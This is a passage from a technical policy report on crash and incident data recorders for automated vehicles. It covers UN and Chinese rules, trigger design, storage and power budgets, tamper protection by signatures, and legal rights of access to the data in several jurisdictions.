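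An ADS may take several seconds to hand over the steering and speed to a human, so a flag that reads "deactivated" may not show exactly when responsibility passes. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council pointed out in September 2026 that the new rules do not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. They want the rules to specify that an early notice telling the human to get ready does not start the handover.

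Suppose an ADS warns the driver at 0 seconds, starts to release the steering at 4 seconds and finishes at 7 seconds, and the car crashes at 5 seconds. The record would show that the human was driving at the time of the crash if the manufacturer placed the deactivation flag at the first warning, or that the ADS was driving if it placed the flag at the end of the handover, and either record would be accurate by the manufacturer's own definition.

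The same group proposes that the ADS should keep the vehicle under safe control until the handover is complete. It would reduce its steering as the human takes over, and could increase it again if the car became unsafe. This would make responsibility clear in the example, because the ADS would still have to keep the car safe at 5 seconds. But because the human and the ADS would both be steering, investigators would need a record of how much each contributed, and flags for the start, completion or abandonment of the handover.

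### Who can read the data

UNECE's guidance on access recommends that the interface for retrieving DSSAD data follow an internationally recognised standard, which would let investigators use the same tool on different makes of vehicle. It also allows restrictions on who can see when a feature went on and off, to comply with data protection rules. These restrictions make sense for a shared car, where the times could reveal one person's movements to another. After a crash like the one in Katy, however, a driver would learn almost nothing from seeing that the feature had gone on and off without seeing when.

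The guidance allows manufacturers to store the data only on their own servers, and a standard interface is less useful when they do. Such an interface would not have helped the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case obtain a recording that Tesla said it did not have.

In May, negotiators planned further guidance on what "readily accessible" means, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN's full guidance document on the new rules was due to go to the World Forum in November 2026 for adoption in March 2027. Regulation No. 185 will probably take effect before that adoption, so manufacturers that apply early may have to agree the details with each approval authority.

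### Reports on vehicles already on the road

The new rules set relatively few pass-or-fail tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use. Approval therefore depends partly on evidence gathered after the vehicle goes on sale.

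Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. An annex to the rules lists the reportable occurrences. These are not limited to crashes, since the guidance also covers faulty maintenance and repairs and failures to reach a minimal risk condition. The July 2026 version of UNECE's guidance on repairs lists failure to follow the manufacturer's repair instructions as one example of a problem.

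This scheme is broader than the US Standing General Order, which requires reports only of crashes. A regulator could learn, before anyone is hurt, that an ADS has repeatedly failed to complete its fallback. The scheme might also reveal traffic violations like Waymo's, if they count as reportable occurrences and the company's monitoring detects them.

Negotiators disagreed about what to do when the ADS stops successfully in a dangerous place. A July revision of the guidance removed provisions about the choice of stopping place from the description of a failed minimal risk condition, and postponed dealing with cases in which a stopped vehicle contributes to a collision. Under the revised wording, a failure means that the ADS did not reach a safe state as described in the manufacturer's safety case. If the safety case allows stopping in a traffic lane, a vehicle that stops there and is hit from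 behind may not count as a failure. Autoware's "succeeded" entry has the same weakness, because it can also be recorded for a stop in a dangerous place.

The United Kingdom has since listed other open questions about this stage, including what the recorder should save after the vehicle stops. This matters in a crash like Cruise's, where the vehicle moved again after stopping.

The ADS rules also define some reporting thresholds by whether the EDR triggers, the carmakers' association OICA and the suppliers' association CLEPA noted in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026). If the EDR does not trigger when a vehicle hits a pedestrian, it may hold no record of the crash, and the crash may also go unreported unless another reporting threshold covers it.

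### Separate talks on EDRs and DSSADs

Until 2026, one informal UN group negotiated the rules for both EDRs and DSSADs, so readers can easily mistake a decision about one for a decision about the other. For example, the argument over sampling rates concerns the EDR in Regulation No. 160 and does not determine the rates for the DSSAD in Regulation No. 185.

In May 2026, the group agreed to continue EDR talks under the UN working party on general vehicle safety and move DSSAD talks to the group responsible for the ADS rules. The ADS group's successor, ADS2, is due to meet for the first time in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

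The split makes sense because a DSSAD's contents depend on how the ADS works, but it leaves a gap between the two recorders. Like the US rule, the text of Regulation No. 160 published by EUR-Lex defines the throttle reading by what the driver requests, but a driverless vehicle has no driver to make that request and may have no pedal. Negotiators put off deciding what an EDR should record in such vehicles until they had studied the overlap with the DSSAD, and in June they assigned the question to the ADS group.

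### Should a near miss trigger a recording?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the vehicle is closing on it. OICA and CLEPA had submitted a position paper on the idea a few days earlier, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. The main argument for the trigger is that near misses and emergency manoeuvres can reveal a fault before it injures anyone. Chen and Hynd include both among the events that recorded data should help explain.

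By March 2026, the negotiators had moved near misses to a second phase of the work, saying that the concepts and their contribution to safety needed clarification. The concern is reasonable, because the obvious definition, a time to collision below a fixed threshold, would include ordinary stops. Suppose an ADS brakes at a gentle 2.5 m/s² to stop 2 m behind a queue of stationary cars. When its speed is *v*, the queue is *v*²/5 + 2 metres away and the time to collision is *v*/5 + 2/*v* seconds, which falls to 1.3 seconds when the vehicle has slowed to about 3 m/s. A trigger set at 1.5 seconds would save a recording at every such stop.

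Engineers could also require a minimum speed. In the same stop, the time to collision is 2.2 seconds at 10 m/s, so a 1.5-second trigger that worked only above that speed would not fire. But it would also not fire during a close call with a child in a car park at 5 m/s.

The European Commission has since tested how well such measures separate crashes from normal driving. Its October 2026 paper used a US dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, time to collision scored 0.832 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For a randomly chosen crash and period of normal driving, it would therefore indicate greater danger in the crash about 83% of the time. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored slightly higher, at 0.883.

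These scores are useful for comparing large numbers of events, but they are too low for a reliable trigger on their own. Because normal driving is far more common than crashes, even a small share of false triggers would soon fill a recorder. The dataset also comes from human drivers, and an ADS may keep different distances.

A simpler option is to save data whenever the vehicle brakes hard to avoid something. In the separate EDR talks, OICA and CLEPA themselves proposed in July 2026 that activation of automatic emergency braking be one of the triggers, and that the time to collision be recorded to a tenth of a second. This trigger is easy to define, but it fires only if the system recognises the danger. Neither it nor a time-to-collision trigger would have saved data on Waymo's school bus violations, because the buses were generally not in the vehicles' path.

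### Why lorries need different triggers

A lorry can hit a car without slowing down much. If a 40-tonne lorry travelling at 80 km/h strikes a stationary 1.5-tonne car and pushes it along, the lorry slows by only 2.9 km/h, far less than the 8 km/h change that typically triggers a car's EDR. If it hits a 75 kg pedestrian, it slows by about 0.15 km/h.

EDRs for heavy vehicles therefore rely on other triggers under Regulation No. 169, including sudden deceleration, the vehicle's last stop and the activation of safety systems. OICA and CLEPA argue that the DSSAD should not use these triggers to save time-series data, because none of them reliably indicates a crash and the recorded period might not include one. They also say the sudden-deceleration trigger is too sensitive for a recorder that has to keep its data for several months. They would instead rely on a collision detected by the ADS, together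 with airbag deployment on vehicles that have airbags or a new independent trigger.

If sharp braking triggers a city bus's recorder twice a week and the recorder has room for ten recordings, newer recordings will replace a crash recording after five weeks unless the recorder protects it from deletion.

Relying mainly on the ADS to detect the collision is riskier. An ADS that fails to detect a cyclist may also fail to detect hitting one, and many heavy vehicles have no airbags to act as a trigger instead. The industry's suggestion of a new independent trigger is therefore the most promising part of its proposal. Contact sensors along the sides of a lorry might serve this purpose, but they would add cost, and kerbs and branches could set them off.

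EDR negotiators have proposed a different remedy for vehicles that stop often. Under a draft change to Regulation No. 169, described by GlobalAutoRegs, the recorder could hold data from one of its triggers in temporary memory and save a permanent copy only if another trigger fired or someone switched the vehicle off. This would reduce wear on the memory chip. But if a crash cut the power without setting off another trigger, the data could be lost before the recorder saved it.

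### Two samples a second or ten

In March 2026, the EDR negotiators chose a sampling rate of 10 Hz over 2 Hz for cars. Regulators wanted the higher rate for reconstructing accidents, while industry objected to the work of implementing it. According to the June notes, however, the two sides still disagreed about the rates, and the figures remained in square brackets.

The regulators have the better argument, since a 2 Hz record can miss a short brake press. The United States will also require 10 Hz as its amended rule takes effect from 2028, so companies that sell cars there have to develop 10 Hz recorders anyway. Cost is a stronger objection for companies that do not sell there.

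Sources differ on the length of the recording. The NTSB has said that European recorders cover 30 seconds, but the original text of Regulation No. 160 requires speed data for only the last five seconds before a crash. Under proposals from OICA and CLEPA now being discussed, recorders would store drowsiness warnings from the last 600 seconds before a collision and distraction warnings from the last 240 seconds.

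A warning is a single event that takes up very little space, which helps explain why industry is willing to accept such long periods. The longer record would still be valuable to investigators. On the San Antonio car, a 240-second record would have shown both warnings the driver received, without relying on data sent to Ford.

The United Kingdom has also proposed a "DCAS status" entry for the EDR. DCAS stands for driver control assistance systems, the UN's term for a group that includes partial automation like BlueCruise. The NTSB wants a similar entry in American EDRs.

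### Protecting the data from fire

Negotiators discussed fire-resistant storage in February 2026 without reaching agreement. They have since moved the survival of crash data and the sensitivity of triggers to a third stage of the EDR work. As of September, they planned to produce a proposal in April 2027.

The Tesla fire in Spring, Texas, illustrates the case for protecting recorders from fire. Battery fires can burn for a long time, so a thin heat shield might not be enough. A stronger enclosure would add weight and cost to every vehicle, although few catch fire.

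Sending a copy to the manufacturer is cheaper, but the vehicle may lose its connection in the crash, and 14 seconds of images take much longer to send than a few event flags. A reasonable compromise would be to send the flags and a short summary immediately and store the rest on a small, protected memory chip. Aircraft recorders use a similar approach, with a hardened enclosure around only the memory.

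### China's separate standard

China published GB 44497-2024, a mandatory national standard, in August 2024, almost two years before the World Forum approved its rules. It covers the data that the recorder saves, how investigators retrieve them, protection against tampering and the recorder's ability to survive a crash. An ADS vehicle sold in China must meet this standard even if it complies with Regulation No. 185, because China is not a party to the 1958 agreement and does not have to accept approvals granted under it.

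China belongs to the 1998 agreement and supported the GTR. In January 2026, its representative told negotiators that the corresponding Chinese regulation was based on the GTR draft and added more detailed provisions. The representative probably meant a broader regulation on the safety of automated driving, since GB 44497-2024 covers only recorders and predates that draft. If the UN and Chinese rules continue to develop separately, a manufacturer may have to configure the same recorder differently for China and Europe, and investigators comparing crashes in the two markets will need to check that entries with similar names mean the same thing.

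## How to design a recorder that answers investigators

The UN and Chinese rules set a minimum for what an ADS must record. Engineers still have to decide how detailed the images should be, how the recorder handles a power failure and who can open its files. They can start from the questions investigators will ask and work back to the data that would answer them.

### How TRL chose its data

Chen and Hynd worked this way when they advised the UK government on the DSSAD. They listed the data in an automated vehicle that might be useful, then worked with TRL's collision investigators to sort it into "must haves" and "nice to haves". For each priority item, they drafted a specification that balanced its value to an investigation against the burden on manufacturers. They reviewed existing standards to confirm that vehicles could supply the data, and worked out what each category reveals and how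 the categories fit together. The Department for Transport submitted the results to the UN negotiators in March 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2025).

The recorded data should show any mismatch between what the ADS planned, what the vehicle did and what the manufacturer claimed it would do. Suppose a safety case states that the vehicle stays still after hitting a person, but the vehicle moves. If the recorded plan was to pull over, the decision contradicted the safety case. If the plan was to stay still, engineers should examine the control software and the brakes. Without a record of the plan, they could not tell these faults apart.

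TRL also wrote plausible incident scenarios to show why each item was needed, and real crashes can serve the same purpose. If Uber's log had omitted the predicted paths, investigators would have known that the software detected Elaine Herzberg early, but not why the car kept going. Predicted paths are therefore a must-have. Without the Cruise vehicle's raw lidar points, investigators could still have seen the pedestrian's legs in the side camera footage. This suggests that lidar points are only nice to have, although on a dark road they could reveal someone the cameras missed.

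### What the existing standards leave out

SAE's J3197 data logger is the closest thing to a ready-made list of what to record. According to *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Chapman, 2022), its contents include the vehicle's location and heading; the braking, steering and acceleration that the ADS requested; and any use of an emergency stop button by a passenger. The logger also keeps four images a second, starting five seconds before the trigger. Annotations on the images show the state of the traffic lights and the trajectory and acceleration of each detected object.

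The annotations let investigators compare the scene with what the ADS detected. Storing them separately would be safer, because a box drawn around a distant pedestrian can cover the few pixels that show the person. The list also omits the vehicle's own planned path. Chapman points out that the list has no entries for the automation switching on or off, which are essential at Level 3, where control can pass to a human.

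The logger starts saving when the vehicle's forward speed changes by more than 0.5 mph within 20 milliseconds, or its sideways speed by that much within 5 milliseconds. Airbags, rollover sensors and pedestrian-impact sensors can also trigger it, as can events the manufacturer chooses, such as anti-lock braking. Chapman considers the speed thresholds so high that the logger could miss serious and even fatal crashes. The criticism is strongest for side impacts, where the threshold amounts to about 4.5 g. The forward threshold is about 1.1 g, slightly more than hard braking usually produces. The Cruise vehicle's peak deceleration of 1.17 g would just have reached it, if it had lasted 20 milliseconds. That margin is too small to rely on, so collisions with pedestrians need a separate trigger.

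In 2023, SAE removed Levels 3 to 5 from its ordinary EDR practice and left them to the data logger (SAE International, *Event Data Recorder*, 2023). A designer therefore needs both the EDR and data logger documents.

Standard 1616.1 from the engineering association IEEE, *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2023), covers time-stamped flags, how a DSSAD and an EDR work together, and protection against tampering. It leaves the tools for reading the data to national and regional rules, so a recorder could meet the standard even if its data can be read only with the manufacturer's software.

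Two other documents suggest items that a designer might overlook. BSI's *PAS 1882:2021* (2021), a British specification for trials of automated vehicles, includes information that the trial's organiser holds but does not use to operate the vehicle. In Tempe, the camera facing the operator provided this kind of information. Chapman lists the data that Germany's 2021 road traffic law requires, including software status, weather, commands from outside the vehicle, and the delay and bandwidth of the vehicle's network connection.

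### From questions to data

A specification that combines these sources with the lessons of past crashes could look like this. "Secured" means the vehicle has stopped and can no longer move by itself.

| Question | Data to record | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was in control? | Who or what was steering, and who or what was controlling the speed; takeover requests | Whole trip | At each change |
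| What did the human do? | Pedal positions, force on the steering wheel, direction of gaze | 60 s before the trigger until secured | 100 Hz; gaze at 10 Hz |
| What was visible? | Images from all cameras | At least 7 s before to 7 s after | 10 Hz |
| What did the system detect? | Every tracked object, with its class, position, speed and confidence levels | 60 s before until secured | 10 Hz |
| What did it decide? | Predicted paths of other road users, the vehicle's planned path, and the reason for any braking or delay | 60 s before until secured | 10 Hz |
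| Did anyone outside influence it? | Questions to remote staff, their answers, the images they saw and the network delay | Whole exchange | At each message |
| What did it command? | Steering, braking and acceleration commands, with the source of each | 60 s before until secured | 100 Hz |
| What did the vehicle do? | Speed, acceleration, rotation, steering angle and the speed of each wheel | 60 s before until secured | 100 Hz |
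| What was faulty? | Fault messages and the measurements behind them | Whole trip | At each change |
| What was it running? | Versions of the software, neural networks, map and settings | Whole trip | At the start and at each change |

The 100 Hz rate captures brief events that a slower recorder could miss. The Cruise vehicle's first stop lasted a twentieth of a second, so it could have fallen between two samples at 10 Hz. The 60-second period is long enough to include both warnings in San Antonio. Recording every tracked object avoids the ambiguity of the lead-vehicle data in Philadelphia.

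The recorder should also log its own operation, because no researcher will be on board to keep notes. It should record when it received a trigger, whether its voltage dropped, and when it began and finished saving. SAE's list includes a flag that shows whether the record is complete. *Building A Multi-Sensor Platform For Autonomous Driving Research* (2026) describes a research car whose camera-recording computer sometimes crashed partway through a drive. Without a written logbook, other researchers would have found the gaps in the data almost impossible to explain.

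### How much memory 14 seconds needs

Suppose a vehicle has six cameras, each saving ten images a second, and the average compressed image is 150 kB. The recorder saves 14 seconds of images, the period given in the UN's GlobalAutoRegs correction of April 2026.

| Data | Assumptions | Size for 14 s |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 6 cameras × 10 a second × 150 kB | 126 MB |
| Detected objects | 50 objects × 10 a second × 40 bytes | 280 kB |
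| Predicted paths | 3 per object × 10 a second × 41 bytes | 861 kB |
| Planned path | 50 points × 10 a second × 8 bytes | 56 kB |
| Commands, motion and human inputs | 40 values × 100 a second × 4 bytes | 224 kB |

Forty bytes are enough for an object's identifier, class, confidence levels, position, speed, acceleration, size, heading and time of first detection. Each predicted path has ten points and a confidence level.

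Images account for about 99% of the total, and everything else takes up only 1.4 MB. Sixty seconds of the other data would take up about 6 MB, so there is little reason to limit the object list and planned path to the same few seconds as the images.

Image resolution is harder to choose. In June 2026, *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (Chen, 2026) described the resolution that investigators need as unresolved in the international negotiations. SAE's logger uses one megapixel or the camera's own resolution. If a one-megapixel image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a person half a metre wide appears about 15 pixels wide at 40 m and 6 pixels wide at 100 m. An investigator could probably recognise a pedestrian at 40 m but might not at 100 m. Doubling the resolution in both directions would double those widths and raise the storage needed for images to roughly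 500 MB.

Raw data would take far more space. The research car's five stereo cameras produced about 3.1 GB a second before compression, which is 43 GB in 14 seconds, or more than 300 times the space allotted to compressed images. An hour would take 11 TB. *Been There, Scanned That* (2025) puts a single 128-beam lidar at 1 gigabit a second, which would add 1.75 GB in 14 seconds. The paper estimates that storing one vehicle's data in the cloud would cost more than $10,000 a month.

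These figures rule out keeping all the raw data, but a compressed recording of the whole trip is more practical. At the rates in the budget, an hour of images and other data takes up about 33 GB, so a 1 TB drive could hold roughly the last 30 hours. A robotaxi operator could then investigate a complaint that arrives the next day, as long as staff copy the relevant part before the vehicle overwrites it. The crash record should go into a separate, better-protected memory.

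The vehicle has to select which data to keep for longer. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (Reis, Rigoll and colleagues, 2026) proposes triggers that combine simple conditions, such as the presence of a person and a speed above some limit. A language model converts an engineer's written request into formal rules, and software on the vehicle checks them as new data arrive. If any trigger fires, the vehicle saves the buffered data and records which trigger fired. An operator could use this method to collect encounters with stopped school buses. A crash recorder also needs triggers that use physical sensors, in case the ADS misses the hazard.

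### Keeping the record through a crash

The amount of data also determines how much reserve energy the recorder needs. In the example, the seven seconds before impact take up about 64 MB. A memory chip that writes 100 MB a second needs 0.64 seconds to save that data, and a recorder drawing 10 W would use 6.4 joules in that time. A capacitor of *C* farads that discharges from 12 to 6 volts supplies ½*C*(12² − 6²) = 54*C* joules, so 0.12 farads would be enough.

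Recording the seven seconds after impact is much harder because the cameras and the computer need power too. If they draw 30 W in total, they use 210 joules, which would require 3.9 farads of capacitance or a small battery. A recorder with a smaller reserve should save the object list, plan and commands first, since these take only a few milliseconds to write. Reserve power does not help if the impact cuts a camera's cable or the trigger never reaches the recorder.

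The recorder must also stop later events from overwriting the crash data. It can lock a saved file so that only an authorised command will release it. UNECE's *UN R160*, a 2026 proposal to amend the UN regulation on EDRs, would clarify when recorders lock data. A 4 GB memory could hold 31 recordings of the size in the example. If the recorder locked a file after every hard stop, it could run out of space before a serious crash, so it should lock only probable collisions and let newer near misses replace older ones. Locking does not protect the data from fire or prevent someone from replacing the whole recorder. *In-vehicle data recording, storage and access management in autonomous vehicles* (2018) suggests pairing the recorder with its vehicle, which would make a substitute easier to detect.

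*Blockchain-inspired Event Recording System for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) points out that nobody can restore or verify data stored only in an EDR once it is damaged, so the vehicle should also send a copy elsewhere. Over a connection of 10 megabits per second, the full record in the example would take 102 seconds to upload, but without the images it would take just over one second. The upload may fail, and whoever holds the copy may lose it or withhold it.

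*Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu et al., 2024) describes a scheme in which the vehicle sends its EDR data to a separate cloud server as well as the manufacturer's, and sends evidence of the upload to a nearby vehicle. In a dispute like the one over Tesla's missing recording, this evidence could show that a copy had existed, but it could not replace the data. A server run by an independent body would be more useful, provided that body kept the data secure. The IEEE standard's aims include security guidelines for cloud-based recorders (IEEE, 2023).

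### What a signature can prove

Investigators also need to know whether anyone has altered the record. A cryptographic hash is a checksum, often 32 bytes long, that changes completely if someone alters even one pixel. But if the hash is stored with the file, someone who alters the file can calculate a new hash and replace the old one.

A digital signature prevents this. A protected chip in the recorder signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate links the public key to that recorder. If the recorder saves data in blocks, each block can include the hash of the one before it, so that a missing block breaks the chain. Someone could still remove the last few blocks without breaking the chain, so the final block needs a signed entry marking the record as complete.

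A valid signature shows that the data have not changed since the recorder signed them, but the sensors may still have been wrong. The Cruise vehicle would have validly signed its incorrect report of a side impact. Anyone who controls the network between the sensors and the recorder can also insert false data before the recorder signs them. T-Box, a recording system described in *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles*, can monitor the data through the vehicle's network gateway, in which case its records are only as trustworthy as the gateway.

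If the manufacturer has a copy of the secret key, it could sign an altered record. To make the alteration detectable, the vehicle could send the original record's hash to an independent body immediately after the crash. The altered record's hash would not match it.

Investigators need other evidence to check whether the data were accurate when recorded. Böhm recommends storing video and photographs, which investigators can compare with a precise three-dimensional measurement of the crash scene. If the object list places a parked car 2 m from its measured position, for example, they should be cautious about the other positions in the list.

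Some researchers would go further and store records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many parties hold and that no single party can easily rewrite. In one framework, nearby vehicles also contribute evidence. Their sensors could reveal that the crashed vehicle's sensors were wrong, which a signature cannot do. But the ledger itself, like a signature, cannot show whether the data was correct when it was recorded. For most crashes, a signed record and a hash held by an independent body would provide similar protection with a much simpler system.

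The last safeguard is the chain of custody, a record of who has had the recorder and its data. Investigators should note the vehicle's condition and document each transfer. They should then make an exact copy of the memory, calculate its hash and work only on the copy. Careful handling cannot recover data that the vehicle overwrote before anyone collected the recorder.

The diagnostic port makes this harder, because a tool that can read the data may also change them. The IEEE standard defines a lock for the port to protect EDR and DSSAD data, whereas *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates* (2024) suggests a USB port under every dashboard to make downloads easier. A read-only port would satisfy both aims, but an owner may still not want every mechanic or passenger to be able to copy the data.

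### Who should be able to read it

Without data, nobody can confirm or disprove a driver's claim that the automation was in control, as Kreutner points out. Drivers and owners therefore have a strong interest in access to the data, but they may also want to keep it private, since it could show that they were speeding or looking at a phone.

Police need to know quickly who was driving, and safety investigators need enough detail to find the cause. Manufacturers want to protect their software from competitors and may also want to avoid liability. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) finds that companies share little safety-critical data beyond what the rules require, and that the datasets they do share mostly cover everyday driving.

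Insurers have to decide who pays. The insurer Allianz (2019) argued that access to crash data should be separate from the commercial market in vehicle data, so that victims receive compensation quickly. This is a good principle, although it also serves Allianz's interests. The UK government is considering giving insurers wider access for pricing and risk modelling as well as for analysing incidents, according to Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*. An owner might reasonably agree to share data to settle a claim but object to the insurer using them to raise next year's premium. *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?* (Allchorne, 2026), an article sponsored by a law firm, advises insurers to request only core sets of data where possible.

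Bystanders are in the weakest position. A recorder with six cameras films them without their consent and possibly without their knowledge. A pedestrian hit by the vehicle may need the recording more than anyone, but has no contract with the vehicle's owner or manufacturer.

A designer can reduce these conflicts by dividing the record into parts and encrypting each with a different key. Police, owners and injured people could all see when the automation was on, along with speed and braking. Investigators and courts could also open the images and the object list. The manufacturer should not hold the only keys, or everyone else would depend on its cooperation, as the police did after the Ford crashes.

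### Four legal approaches

The law determines who can use those keys, and the rules differ among the United States, the European Union, Germany and the United Kingdom (under its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*).

| Law | Main data covered | Main right of access | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Driver Privacy Act | Data in an EDR | Vehicle's owner or lessee | In force since 2015 |
| EU Data Act | Data from connected products, including cars | User, and anyone the user chooses | Has applied since September 2025 |
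| German Road Traffic Act | Data from automated driving | Authorities, and people with a legal claim | In force; main provisions date from 2017 and 2021 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Evidence about incidents | Government-appointed investigators | Most provisions await detailed regulations |

The US Driver Privacy Act, part of the FAST Act of 2015, gives a vehicle's owner or lessee control of its EDR data, with exceptions that include consent and court orders. Researchers may also download the data if they do not disclose personal information or the vehicle identification number, according to *Methods to Estimate Advanced Driver Assistance System Penetration Rates*. The Act is a poor fit for an ADS because it covers only EDR data, which do not include video. A robotaxi's owner is often the company whose software was driving, so the Act lets that company withhold the EDR data from a pedestrian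 the vehicle hit.

To protect privacy, EU rules exclude the vehicle identification number, the location, any information about the driver, and the date and time from EDR data, according to the text published by EUR-Lex. This makes it harder to trace a person's movements, but investigators need other evidence to link a record to a particular crash. EU law also defines an EDR as a system whose only purpose is to record critical data around a collision, according to CIRCABC's *Event Data Recorder Implementation Plan*. A designer who wants to record a whole trip would probably have to keep that function separate from the EDR.

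The Data Act lets a car's user obtain data that the car generates and pass them to someone else, such as an independent expert. However, its recitals exclude information that proprietary algorithms derive from several sensors, for example through sensor fusion, so a manufacturer could argue that it need not hand over the object list. The General Data Protection Regulation also applies where the data identify a person. It gives people a right to their own personal data, which may help a pedestrian who appears in the images, but the company must also protect the privacy of anyone else in them.

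Germany's law is more specific. Section 63a of the Road Traffic Act, added in 2017, requires cars with automated driving functions to store the time and position whenever control passes between the human and the system, the system requests a takeover, or the system has a technical fault. Anyone with a legal claim from a crash can obtain the data if they need it for the claim. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash. AHEAD (2019), a group that proposed a data format for crash recorders, argued in a position paper that storing crash data protects consumers. It complained that even experts could not tell which cars recorded which data, or whether anyone could read the data.

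The 2021 amendments added rules for vehicles that drive without a human driver on board. The vehicle's registered keeper must store data whenever the remote supervisor intervenes and after any accident, near-accident or malfunction. Chapman notes that the law does not clearly define a near-accident, so two companies could apply the rule differently.

The UK's Act relies more on official investigation. Sections 62 to 72 provide for investigators, give them powers over people, premises and road traffic, make it an offence to impede them, and cover the reporting of their findings. Section 73 deals with the protection of information. The investigators' powers could help them obtain data from a company's servers as well as from the vehicle, but do not by themselves give an injured person a copy.

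Much of this is not yet in operation. SHMA's *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation* (2026) says that almost all the Act's provisions depend on secondary legislation. A government call for evidence on that legislation, with 125 questions, closed in March 2026. In June the government opened a consultation, *Automated vehicles*, on the safety principles it will use to authorise vehicles. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) expects full implementation in the second half of 2027.

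British rules are likely to require DSSADs in vehicles with automated lane keeping to retain data for three years and four months, according to Keoghs' *Autonomous Vehicles Policy*. The period probably reflects the three years an injured person in England and Wales normally has to start a claim, plus four months to serve it on the defendant. Keoghs says it is still unclear who must prove what when data are incomplete, missing or withheld. A signed log of the recorder's operation would help a court decide whether the recorder failed, never received a trigger, or saved a file that someone later deleted.
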